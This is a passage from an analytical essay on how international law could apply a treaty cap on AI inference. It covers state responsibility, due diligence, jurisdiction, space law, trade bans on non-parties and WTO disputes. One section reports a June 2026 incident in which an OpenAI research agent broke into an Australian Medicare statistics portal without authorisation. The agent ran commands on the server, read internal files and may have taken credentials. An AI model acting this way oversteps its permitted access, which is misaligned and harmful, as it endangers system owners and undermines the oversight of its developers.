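The drafters could avoid the question of attribution for parties by borrowing wording from the Montreal Protocol, which requires each party to "ensure" that its consumption stays below the ceiling. If private importers push consumption over the ceiling, the party has breached its own obligation, whether or not the importers were acting for the government. An inference limit with the same wording would make each party answerable for whatever inference the charging rule assigned to it.

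### Helping another state exceed its limit

Under Article 16 of the Commission's articles, a state that helps another state break international law is responsible if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful if the helper did it. Suppose Arden, a party, runs government inference on chips in other countries and exceeds its limit because the charging rule counts that work against Arden.

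| Who supplies the extra chips | Responsibility of the supplier's state under Article 16 |
|---|---|
| The government of Belmar, a party, knowing that Arden is over its limit | Probably responsible |
| The government of Belmar, unaware of this | Not responsible |
| A private company in Belmar, without government involvement | Not responsible, although Belmar may have broken a duty to supervise it |
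| The government of Corvia, a non-party, knowing everything | Not responsible, because the limit does not bind Corvia |

The first answer is only probable because lawyers disagree about whether the helper must intend to assist the breach or only know about it. The last row matters more because Arden would naturally look for chips in Corvia, whose government risks nothing under this article, though Arden itself would still be in breach.

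### The duty of due diligence

A state can break international law by failing to restrain a company, even when the company acts entirely on its own behalf. The duty of due diligence requires the state to take reasonable measures, but not to succeed. This duty developed through disputes about physical harm.

In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, a privately owned smelter in British Columbia released sulphur dioxide that drifted into Washington State and damaged crops and trees. Canada had already agreed to pay $350,000. The arbitrators awarded another $78,000 in 1938, and in 1941 they ordered controls on the smelter's emissions. They held that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, but that this rule applies only if the case is "of serious consequence" and the evidence of injury is clear and convincing.

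In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the ICJ held Albania responsible after two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946 and more than 40 sailors died. The Court could not establish who had laid the mines, but it found that Albania had watched the channel so closely that it must have known about them, yet gave no warning. The Court said every state has a duty not to knowingly allow its territory to be used "for acts contrary to the rights of other States". It also cautioned that control over a territory does not by itself prove knowledge of everything that happens there.

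In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina sued Uruguay over two mills planned beside the river that forms their border. The Court explained that due diligence means adopting suitable rules and enforcing them against both public and private operators. A state must assess the environmental impact beforehand if a project may cause significant harm across a border. Uruguay had failed to inform Argentina properly through their joint river commission, but Argentina could not prove that the one mill in operation had caused unlawful pollution.

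The ICJ applied the duty to a global problem in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. States must take care to prevent significant harm to the climate system, which includes regulating companies. The wrongful act is the failure to take that care, not the emission. The Court found that states outside the climate treaties still have customary duties, and if they do not cooperate with the treaty parties in an equivalent way, they must show that their policies meet those duties. An advisory opinion does not bind states, but it carries considerable weight as a statement of the law.

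#### Whether hosting excess inference is a harm

Hosting inference above another group's limit does not fit these cases well. Fumes from Trail destroyed Washington farmers' crops, whereas an answer from a server in Corvia reaches Lisbon because someone there asked for it. Portugal's own limit becomes less effective. If that counted as an injury, any coalition could bind the rest of the world by agreeing on a limit and treating anything above it as harm, and Article 34 would have very little effect.

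The climate opinion gives the parties a better argument, since the Court would not let states escape the duty by staying outside the treaties. But that duty rests on decades of evidence that emissions cause serious damage everywhere. The treaties helped to show what reasonable care requires, but emissions cause harm whether or not a treaty exists. No comparable scientific assessment links a particular amount of inference to damage in other countries.

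This could change, especially for particular uses. If researchers established that large-scale automated AI research seriously endangered other countries, the limit in an agreement might become evidence of the care that every state should take. Recording the scientific findings behind the limit would help drafters keep that possibility open. They would still face an argument about the type of harm, because the Commission's separate 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm cover only activities that cause harm through their "physical consequences".

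Hosting inference that directly helps someone to attack another country is closer to *Corfu Channel*. If a criminal group used a model in Corvia to break into hospitals in Lisbon, and Portugal sent Corvia the server's address and the evidence, Corvia could hardly claim ignorance. Governments still disagree about how firmly the duty applies to computer networks. In 2015 a UN expert group recommended, only as a voluntary norm, that states not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. The United Kingdom said in 2021 that state practice had not yet established a specific customary rule of due diligence for cyberspace.

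Host governments also have an incentive not to find out who uses their data centres. A country that collects the names of data centre customers, as Malaysia plans to, will find it harder to claim later that it did not know about a dangerous one. *Pulp Mills* weakens this incentive, because a state that never checks private operators may have failed in its duty for that reason alone.

### Making rules for conduct abroad and enforcing them there

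Belmar has more power over its own companies than over Corvia. Under international law, a state can make rules that apply to conduct abroad, but it can normally enforce them only within its own borders.

The classic case is the *Lotus*, which the ICJ's predecessor decided in 1927. A French steamer had hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people aboard the Turkish ship. When the steamer reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted one of the steamer's officers. The court allowed this, holding that states have wide freedom to apply their laws to events outside their territory. But it also held that a state may not exercise its power "in any form" in another state's territory without permission. Turkey's prosecution complied with this rule because the officer had come to Turkey.

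States now usually justify a rule for conduct abroad by some connection to the state, such as the nationality of the person or company or the effects at home. The EU's rule on AI output used in the Union and the American rule on chip rentals both govern conduct abroad. The American rule stretches the available connections further, because it applies wherever the chips go. Portugal could similarly forbid a Lisbon company to buy unlicensed inference anywhere in the world. It could fine the company, seize its assets in Portugal and question its directors there, but it could not send inspectors to Corvia without Corvia's consent.

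Accessing a foreign server over a network can draw the same objection from the host state as sending officers there. In 2000 the FBI lured two Russian hackers to Seattle, captured their passwords and used the passwords to copy data from computers in Russia. An American court accepted the evidence, but Russia's security service opened a criminal case against an FBI agent for the intrusion. An inspectorate that checked workloads in a non-party's data centre by logging in without permission could expect a similar response.

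The lawful alternative is to ask the other state for help, but many agreements on extradition and criminal evidence let a state refuse if the conduct is not a crime under its own law. Exceeding an inference limit would not be a crime in a country that has no such limit.

### The breach of an Australian health portal

A case from June 2026 shows what a government does when inference causes trouble across a border and no agreement covers it. An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task, broke into an Australian government website while OpenAI was training and evaluating its models. No user in Australia or foreign customer was involved. OpenAI had given the model a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The experimental model was for internal use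 and did not have all the safeguards of the company's public products.

The agent was supposed to use published statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, puts the intrusion at about 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian eastern time. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Without an account or password, it got the server to carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read internal files and created a small test file on the server.

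The portal held totals on health care use but no individual medical records. OpenAI's accounts differ on whether the agent took credentials, such as passwords and access keys. In its first email to the government, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed any, but its later statement, reproduced by IT-Online, lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved.

OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, while reviewing earlier activity after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI emailed the government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and 29 days after that record. The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, found it the next afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

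#### Whom Australia held to account

Australia directed its public complaints at OpenAI. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised the matter with the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and that the government set up a task force. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that its models had accessed government websites in ways "they were not authorised to". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), he agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it.

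Nobody has been charged. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said in September that the incident raised questions about whether the law had been broken, ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports. The federal police later told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not begun investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The same article says the breach broke no current law, but that is a journalist's wording, not a court's finding. Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether this was why OpenAI had avoided charges, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

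On 10 November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, and it plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report incidents quickly. One recommendation is to consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm and whose models then cause it. Until such laws pass, companies decide for themselves whether to report incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged this to parliament, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

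Australia can make these rules for American developers because the effects occur in Australia. The rules will be easiest to enforce against companies with staff, customers or data centres there. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* reports that a parliamentary committee proposed using that kind of presence as leverage, by requiring companies that train frontier models in Australia to give the country's signals intelligence agency early access to the models.

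#### Whether a state was responsible

Press reports of the incident do not mention any claim by Australia that the United States or any other state was responsible. Australia could have raised the matter privately, so the lack of a reported claim is weak evidence of its legal view.

A claim would have been difficult on the known facts. Nothing suggests that the US government instructed OpenAI, controlled the test or adopted the result, so Articles 8 and 11 give no basis for attributing OpenAI's conduct to the United States. A due-diligence claim would need evidence that a government knew or should have known of the danger, but even OpenAI did not notice the breach for almost two months. Albanese also called the breach's direct implications minor, which would make it hard to show significant harm.

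OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age. A home government that knew this and required nothing of its companies would have a weaker excuse if another incident occurred.

The published accounts do not identify the country where the model ran. It may not have been the United States, where OpenAI has its headquarters, because a provider can use chips in many countries. Network records might not show the location either. In a related incident, OpenAI's agents reached another Australian health agency's website through third-party browsing and download services, so the visible address could have belonged to one of those services. If the chips were outside the United States, a due-diligence claim based on territory would concern the host state, which may have known even less than the US government did.

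### The Outer Space Treaty as a model

Space law avoids most of these difficulties. Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states internationally responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. It also requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities by the appropriate state.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty was a Cold War compromise. The Soviet Union wanted only governments to operate in space, while the United States wanted to allow companies too. Most lawyers read the article as treating private space activities as the state's own, although some think it only requires the state to ensure that companies follow the treaty.

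An inference limit could adapt the article in one sentence that makes each party responsible for inference by providers with their seat in its territory, wherever the chips are, and requires it to authorise and continuously supervise that inference. If such a clause had covered harm by AI agents and bound the United States in June 2026, Australia could have taken its complaint to the US government without finding out where the model ran or what American officials knew.

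Governments accepted this responsibility in 1967, when hardly any private company operated in space. They would be taking on much more with AI, where companies already serve hundreds of millions of people. Under a milder version in the law of the sea, a state that sponsors a company's deep seabed mining must supervise the company, but is not liable for the company's breach if the state took all necessary and appropriate measures. An international tribunal confirmed this in 2011 and warned against "sponsoring States of convenience", where companies might register to get lighter rules. Applied to AI, either version would bind only the states that joined, so a provider could move its seat to a state that had not, such as Corvia.

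### Data centres in orbit

Chips in orbit are in no state's territory, so a rule that assigns inference to states only by territory would miss them. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it. An inference limit could therefore treat chips on a satellite as if they were in the state of registry, and make the operator's home state responsible if no party had registered the satellite.

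When a space object has more than one launching state, those states must agree on which one registers it. A state counts as a launching state if it launches the object, pays for or arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility. If an operator in Luxembourg bought a launch from an American company, for example, either state could register the satellite. If Corvia were one of the launching states, the operator would have a reason to prefer it as the state of registry, because Article VI would make Corvia responsible for the satellite as a space activity but not for exceeding an inference limit that Corvia had never joined.

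Early orbital computing hardware was small. In May 2025 a Chinese project launched twelve satellites that use onboard AI to process data. That November the American company Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100, on which it later ran a small language model from Google. At one byte per parameter, Mistral Large 4 would need 14 such chips just to hold its weights. Google announced plans for two test satellites by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres, though the size of the application is weak evidence of how many it will build.

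An orbital data centre would be easier to find than a hundred chips in a shipping container, because governments and companies track launches and satellites. But inspectors could not visit it in orbit, so they would have to count the chips before launch.

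## Measures toward states outside the agreement

A provider could choose Corvia for its headquarters, servers or satellites because Corvia has not joined the agreement and the parties cannot bind it without its consent. The parties can still restrict what they sell to Corvia and buy from it, and they can make membership attractive. The published drafts rely mainly on refusing to sell chips to states outside the agreement, which would limit inference only slowly. Refusing to buy Corvia's inference would work faster, but it might breach trade law.

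### Non-party provisions in the drafts

Two draft texts address states that do not join. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The treaty's drafters warn that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. The other, a November 2025 text by Scher and colleagues, uses most of the same wording.

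Under both drafts, a company that wants to sell AI chips to a buyer in another party can expect approval, while a sale to a non-party faces a "presumption of denial". That presumption also covers the machines that make AI chips. Another clause requires authorisation to sell non-parties any other chips made with 28-nanometre technology, which dates from around 2011, or anything finer. This would include processors for ordinary phones and laptops.

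Neither draft stops a non-party's companies from renting chips inside a party, because inspectors monitor those chips anyway. The commentary in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that the parties could later ban such rentals, and API access too. Under a training limit, allowing rentals does little harm, since inspectors only have to confirm that nobody is training a forbidden model. But under an inference limit that counted use by chip location, a Corvian company renting chips in Belmar would use up Belmar's allowance. A ban would free that allowance but give Corvian companies a reason to buy their own chips, which inspectors couldn't monitor, so Belmar might do better to ration the rentals.

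The drafts contain no specific ban on buying AI services from non-parties. In a post about states that stay out, MIRI recommends one, so that foreign companies with lower safety costs cannot undercut those in the coalition. MIRI's ban would apply to services "developed in non-party countries", but to limit inference it would have to depend on where the chips and the provider are. As worded, it would not cover an American model served from Corvia, because the developer is based in a party to the agreement. If China stayed out, a Lisbon hospital might breach the ban by buying access to a Chinese open-weight model, even if the model ran on registered chips in Portugal.

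Both drafts also allow "protective actions" when there is credible evidence that any state, party or not, is working toward superintelligence. Except in emergencies, governments must first try milder steps such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that they may sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. Selling too many chatbot answers would not by itself justify protective actions against a Corvian company.

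The legal basis for using force is doubtful even against a dangerous project. The drafts invoke Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and running a data centre is not an armed attack. The parties promise one another not to treat a protective action as aggression, but Corvia has made no such promise and could call an air strike on its territory an unlawful use of force.

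The Security Council could remove much of this difficulty, because its binding resolutions apply to every UN member, including states that have rejected a treaty. The United States, China, Britain, France and Russia would each have to support such a resolution or abstain.

### Control of the chip supply

MIRI's case for denying chips rests on how few companies can make them:

| Step | Companies that dominate it, according to MIRI | Home |
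|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | United States |
| Manufacture of the processor | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

A state outside the agreement needs every step of AI chip production, so the policy could survive if one supplier country refused to join. If South Korea refused, for example, Corvia could buy memory there but would still have no processors to attach it to. The policy fails if an outside state can perform all the steps itself, even with older methods. MIRI describes China as trying to replicate each step, with slow progress.

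Taiwan's chip factories are essential, but China would object to Taiwan joining as a state. Scher and colleagues point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Taiwan has not joined but whose principles it says it follows. International inspectors visit Taiwan's nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the United States. Taiwan's chip factories could come under a similar arrangement.

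#### Chips that non-parties already hold

Denying a country new chips does not remove the ones it already has. MIRI expects those stocks to matter less as chips break down and become obsolete, and Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip typically lasts only a few years.

A country that loses chips every year can still run more inference if its software and models improve fast enough. Suppose Corvia owns 20,000 H100s and loses a fifth of them every year. After three years it has 10,240, enough to hold 640 copies of a trillion-parameter model at 16 chips each. If better software and smaller models doubled the number of answers per chip each year, the remaining chips would answer about four times as many questions as the original 20,000 did. Doubling is an assumption, but a cautious one compared with the 73-fold yearly fall in running costs that Ruiloba Portilla found on one set of tests.

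MIRI's draft would slow such improvements by banning research into more efficient AI. An inference limit without a research ban would let engineers in party states keep publishing better methods, which Corvia's providers could use on old chips. MIRI accepts that non-parties may continue their own research, but thinks a state with few chips would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage.

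MIRI also expects that non-parties without large numbers of advanced chips could not run the best existing models at a competitive cost. Higher prices would hurt Corvia as a commercial hub but would not deter someone who wanted only a few dangerous answers.

#### If China stays out

Both drafts depend on China's participation. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They also acknowledge that China has "an emerging domestic supply chain that produces some notable AI chips".

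The coalition would still have some leverage. If every country where Chinese companies rent chips joined the coalition and ended the rentals, China would lose about 38% of its chip supply, by IAPS's uncertain estimates. The remaining 1.1 million H100-equivalents could hold nearly 69,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model.

China could also sell chips to Corvia. With those chips and the open-weight models that Chinese developers publish, Corvia could run a complete AI service without anything from any party to the agreement. Chip denial is therefore a plausible way to restrain small states if China is in the agreement, but a weak one otherwise. Without China, the parties could still limit what their own companies and residents use, but they would have little control over how much inference the rest of the world runs.

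### The Montreal Protocol's trade bans

The ozone treaty restricted both imports from and exports to countries that had not joined it. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, parties had to stop importing the first group of controlled chemicals from non-parties as of 1 January 1990, and stop exporting them to non-parties as of 1 January 1993. The group consisted of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and aerosols, and halons, used in fire extinguishers.

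The article also required parties to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Parties that did not object to the list had to ban imports of those products too. Parties also had to discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals, and give no new subsidies, credits or insurance for exporting factories to make them.

Each layer has a rough counterpart in AI:

| Montreal Protocol | Inference limit |
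|---|---|
| The chemical | Live inference from a non-party's servers |
| A product that contains it | Software that calls those servers while in use |
| A product made with it that does not contain it | A finished report, design or program |
| Factories and technology | Chips, data-centre equipment and loans to pay for them |

#### The exception for states that comply

Under an exception in Article 4, parties may trade with a country that has not joined if their annual meeting determines that it fully complies with the controls and has submitted data to prove it. According to UNEP, in 1993 the parties extended this exemption for four countries until the next annual meeting, provided the countries submitted figures by March 1994 showing that they had complied during 1993. One government asked for more time because it already complied with the treaty but had not finished ratifying an amendment.

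An inference limit could use the same exception for Taiwan, or for a country whose parliament was slow to ratify. The evidence would be harder to judge than it was for ozone, where an official could compare a country's declared production with trade figures. Corvia would have to open its chip register, and probably its data centres, before the parties could believe it was respecting a ceiling. An exemption based only on Corvia's own declaration would encourage it to claim compliance and keep selling.

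#### Goods made with CFCs but not containing them

Electronics factories used a CFC to clean circuit boards, but the solvent evaporated, so a finished radio might contain none. Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol required the parties to decide by 1 January 1994 whether it was feasible to ban or restrict imports from non-parties of goods made with controlled substances but not containing them. AI outputs present the same problem, because an architect in a state outside the agreement can use any amount of inference to design a building and then sell only the drawings to a client in a member state.

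The parties decided in November 1993 not to ban these imports. UNEP's *Decision V/17* states that it is "not feasible to impose a ban or restriction" on them "at this stage", and asks the treaty's technology panel to review the question regularly. UNEP's *Restrictions on trade with non-parties* lists no later decision on the subject.

The decision itself gives no reasons. Stephen Andersen, a co-chair of the technology panel, had explained them at a preparatory meeting, recorded in UNEP's *Report Of The Ninth Meeting Of The Open-Ended Working Group* (1993), and he spoke again at the meeting that took the decision, recorded in UNEP's *Report of the 5th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1993). They carry over to AI unevenly:

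| Reason given in 1993 | Does it apply to AI outputs? |
|---|---|
| Many products kept no trace of the chemical | Yes. Finished text or code often gives no reliable sign that a model wrote it |
| Testing the others would be complicated and expensive | Yes. Watermarks could help, but a Corvian provider could leave them out |
| Countries might finish phasing out the chemicals before the tests were ready | No. An inference limit might last indefinitely |
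| Almost all countries able to export such goods had ratified | Only if membership is very wide |
| More restrictions would not persuade more states to join | Unknown |

The first two reasons explain why the parties could not enforce a ban, and the next two explain why they could manage without one. The parties to an inference agreement would probably be unable to enforce a ban and also unable to manage without one. If Corvia stayed out, its architects could undercut their capped competitors in Lisbon for years, and some Lisbon firms would open offices in Corvia.

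Live inference is easier to restrict than its products, because when a Lisbon company buys it from a Corvian provider, the purchase leaves an invoice. The parties could ban such purchases and accept most finished work, while acting against individual projects that involved a prohibited use. Some inference would still escape the cap inside imported drawings and software, but customs officers would not have to guess whether a person had produced them.

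### The WTO and online gambling

A ban on buying inference from Corvia would restrict trade in services. If Corvia belonged to the World Trade Organization (WTO), it could bring a complaint there. A small country has won a similar case.

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state with fewer than 100,000 people, had an online gambling industry that took bets from Americans. Antigua said that in 1999 the industry's revenue exceeded a tenth of the country's gross domestic product. American federal law prohibited the bets, and Antigua brought a complaint against the United States in March 2003.

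It relied on the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), under which each WTO member lists the services it will open to foreign companies. One way to provide a service is cross-border supply, in which only the service crosses the border. An Antiguan betting site and a Corvian AI model both work this way. The United States had opened "other recreational services (except sporting)" to cross-border supply without restrictions. USTR's *Appellant Submission of the United States of America* denied that this covered gambling. The WTO's judges disagreed, and held that a complete ban amounted to a quota of zero, which the agreement forbids in a sector that a country has opened.

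The United States also defended its laws under the GATS exception for measures "necessary to protect public morals or to maintain public order". The first panel rejected this defence because the United States had not consulted Antigua about alternatives to a ban. The Appellate Body overturned that finding in *United States* (2005) and accepted that the American laws were necessary.

The United States still lost on a narrower point, because a country that uses the exception must not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries. Another American law, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races, and the United States had not shown that its prohibition applied to domestic companies as well as foreign ones.

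#### What Antigua gained

The victory did little for Antigua's betting sites. The United States kept its ban, and in March 2007 a compliance panel reported that the country had not corrected the violation. The United States then began withdrawing gambling from its list of open services and negotiated compensation with other WTO members.

That December, arbitrators allowed Antigua up to $21 million a year in retaliation, which could include suspending protection for American copyrights and other intellectual property. Antigua had asked for $3.4 billion. The US trade office's *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services* still lists the dispute as "Pending".

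A coalition of large economies could therefore probably withstand losing a case to Corvia. Losing one to China would be more serious, because China trades enough for its retaliation to harm the coalition's economies.

#### Applying the ruling to inference

Many WTO members, including the United States and the EU, have opened data processing and other computer services to foreign suppliers. No WTO panel has decided whether these categories include answering questions with an AI model. A separate GATS rule requires each member to treat suppliers from all other members equally, so a party that admitted Belmar's providers and banned Corvia's would need a justification even if it had never opened the sector.

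The party could defend a ban on dangerous uses by invoking public order or another exception that protects human life. A cap on total inference is harder to defend, because the party would have to explain why an answer from Corvia threatens society when the same answer from Belmar does not. Its best reply is that only Belmar's answers count against a ceiling. That reply would be weaker if the party exempted its own banks or army contractors from the ceiling, much as the horse-racing law weakened the American case.

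An exception like the one in the Montreal Protocol would help. If a Corvian provider could sell to Lisbon once Corvia accepted equivalent controls, the ban would depend on a state's conduct and not just on whether it had joined the agreement. This kind of flexibility persuaded WTO judges in a dispute about shrimp. They had faulted an American import ban that in practice required foreign fleets to copy US measures for protecting sea turtles, but in 2001 they accepted a revised version that also admitted shrimp from countries with comparably effective programmes.

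#### The security exception

GATS also lets a member take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". This exception looks more promising because its wording leaves much to the government's own judgement, but it applies only in listed circumstances. For most inference, the relevant one would be a "war or other emergency in international relations", although a separate provision covers services that supply a military.

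The United States maintains that each government decides for itself whether the WTO's security exception applies. WTO panels have rejected that view. In 2019 a panel accepted Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit because relations between the two countries had deteriorated into an obvious emergency. In 2022 other panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium after finding no emergency of comparable gravity. Trade restrictions on a peaceful country over AI inference in its data centres would be closer to the steel and aluminium case.

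A losing government can often prevent such a ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which stopped hearing appeals in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. The United States made such appeals in the steel cases.

The public-order defence is therefore the better argument in peacetime for a party that wants to comply with WTO law. The security exception would suit a real crisis, or a government willing to lose the case. The same choice arises for chip exports, which come under the WTO's rules on goods. China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022, and the United States replied that national security was not a matter for the WTO to settle.

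The parties could avoid the argument by obtaining permission in advance. GATS does not prevent a country from carrying out its UN Charter obligations to maintain peace, so a binding Security Council resolution would protect the ban. Alternatively, WTO members can waive their own rules. They did so in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, whose participants refuse to trade rough diamonds with outsiders in order to stop diamond sales from financing rebel armies. A waiver formally needs the support of three-quarters of the members, but they prefer to decide by consensus, so Corvia would have a chance to block it.

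### The costs of exclusion

A country with no plan to become a haven for foreign providers may still stay outside the agreement because it lacks the officials to run a chip register. The drafts would deny it AI chips and require authorisation for it to buy many ordinary ones. If the parties also banned remote access, its hospitals and schools could lose services they couldn't realistically replace. MIRI expects smaller countries to hesitate to join because monitoring costs are large relative to their economies and they have less intelligence capacity.

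Large countries can retaliate. MIRI suggests restricting non-parties' access to raw materials for AI hardware, but China dominates the refining of several of them. In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, to the United States a day after the US government tightened its chip controls, though it later suspended the ban. If China stayed out of an inference limit, the parties might need its metals more urgently than it needed their chips.

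Exclusion can also strengthen the chip industry it is meant to hold back. Countries that cannot buy from Nvidia may buy from a non-party that makes chips, and those sales would fund better factories. This objection is serious if China is outside the agreement, but much weaker if no outside state can make competitive chips. MIRI's answer is to recruit the countries that hold the most chips first, using economic incentives and then, if necessary, sanctions.

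A large market can also lead states to relax their restrictions on a non-party. India never joined the NPT, yet in 2008 the countries that control nuclear exports agreed to let it buy civilian nuclear fuel and reactors. A non-party with a large market could reasonably expect chip sellers to eventually want its business back.

An import ban puts more pressure on outside states as membership grows. Suppose Corvia's providers sell 100 million chip-hours a year at $2 each, for $200 million. A perfectly enforced ban would cost them $40 million if 20% of those sales go to parties and $160 million if 80% do. The larger loss would give Corvia a good reason to negotiate. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 but did not have to stop imports from non-parties until 1990 or exports to them until 1993, which allowed time for membership to grow.

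### Reasons to join

Under MIRI's proposal, members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial purposes. Poorer members would also receive technical help and contributions to their costs. If Arden set aside just 2% of its 100,000 H100s for countries without large data centres, those 2,000 chips could hold 125 copies of a trillion-parameter model.

Such an offer has to hold even during a political dispute. A finance minister deciding whether to give up an independent data centre would remember how quickly Anthropic cut off foreign users when the US government ordered it to. One remedy is a reserve like the International Atomic Energy Agency's in Kazakhstan, from which an eligible country can buy reactor fuel if its normal supply fails for political reasons. An AI agreement could similarly keep chips under international control, in several countries, for members whose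 provider had cut them off. The reserve would also need copies of good models, so some developers would have to license their weights to it in advance.

Members could also run approved inference on their own soil. But a member that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and, within that period, surrender its larger chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. Otherwise a state could join, fill its data centres with chips and leave. The clause might also deter a country that hopes to build its economy on data centres from joining, because the decision would be too hard to reverse.

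The two drafts also distribute costs and power differently:

| | Annotated treaty draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the regular budget | All parties, on a scale based on UN contributions | Members of the executive council |
| Who sits on the executive council | 15 states, including the five permanent members of the Security Council | The United States and China at first |
| Who can block an amendment | Any party | Any member of the executive council |

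A poor country would pay less under the later draft than under the earlier one, but it would have almost no say. The United States and China could change its obligations without its vote, and its only reliable way to protest would be to leave. The earlier draft gives it a vote. A compromise might combine the later draft's budget with the earlier one's voting rules, although the two largest powers would then be funding an organisation that other countries could obstruct.

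Money helped the ozone treaty gain members. Its Multilateral Fund paid developing countries to replace the controlled chemicals, and the treaty gave them later deadlines. In 1993 the fund's chair proposed a budget of $510 million for the next three years. She reported that the number of developing members had risen dramatically, and expected many of the roughly 50 developing countries still outside to join within a year or two. The trade bans were in force at the same time, so the figures don't show how much of the growth was due to the money and how much to the threat of the bans.

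Donors to the fund still owed 19% of their contributions for 1991 and 1992, and consumption of the chemicals in developing member countries had risen by 54%. The later deadlines allowed for some growth, and an inference limit would probably have to do the same. A country that runs almost no inference today will not accept a ceiling near its present level, so its allowance would have to rise for some years before the limit restricted its use.
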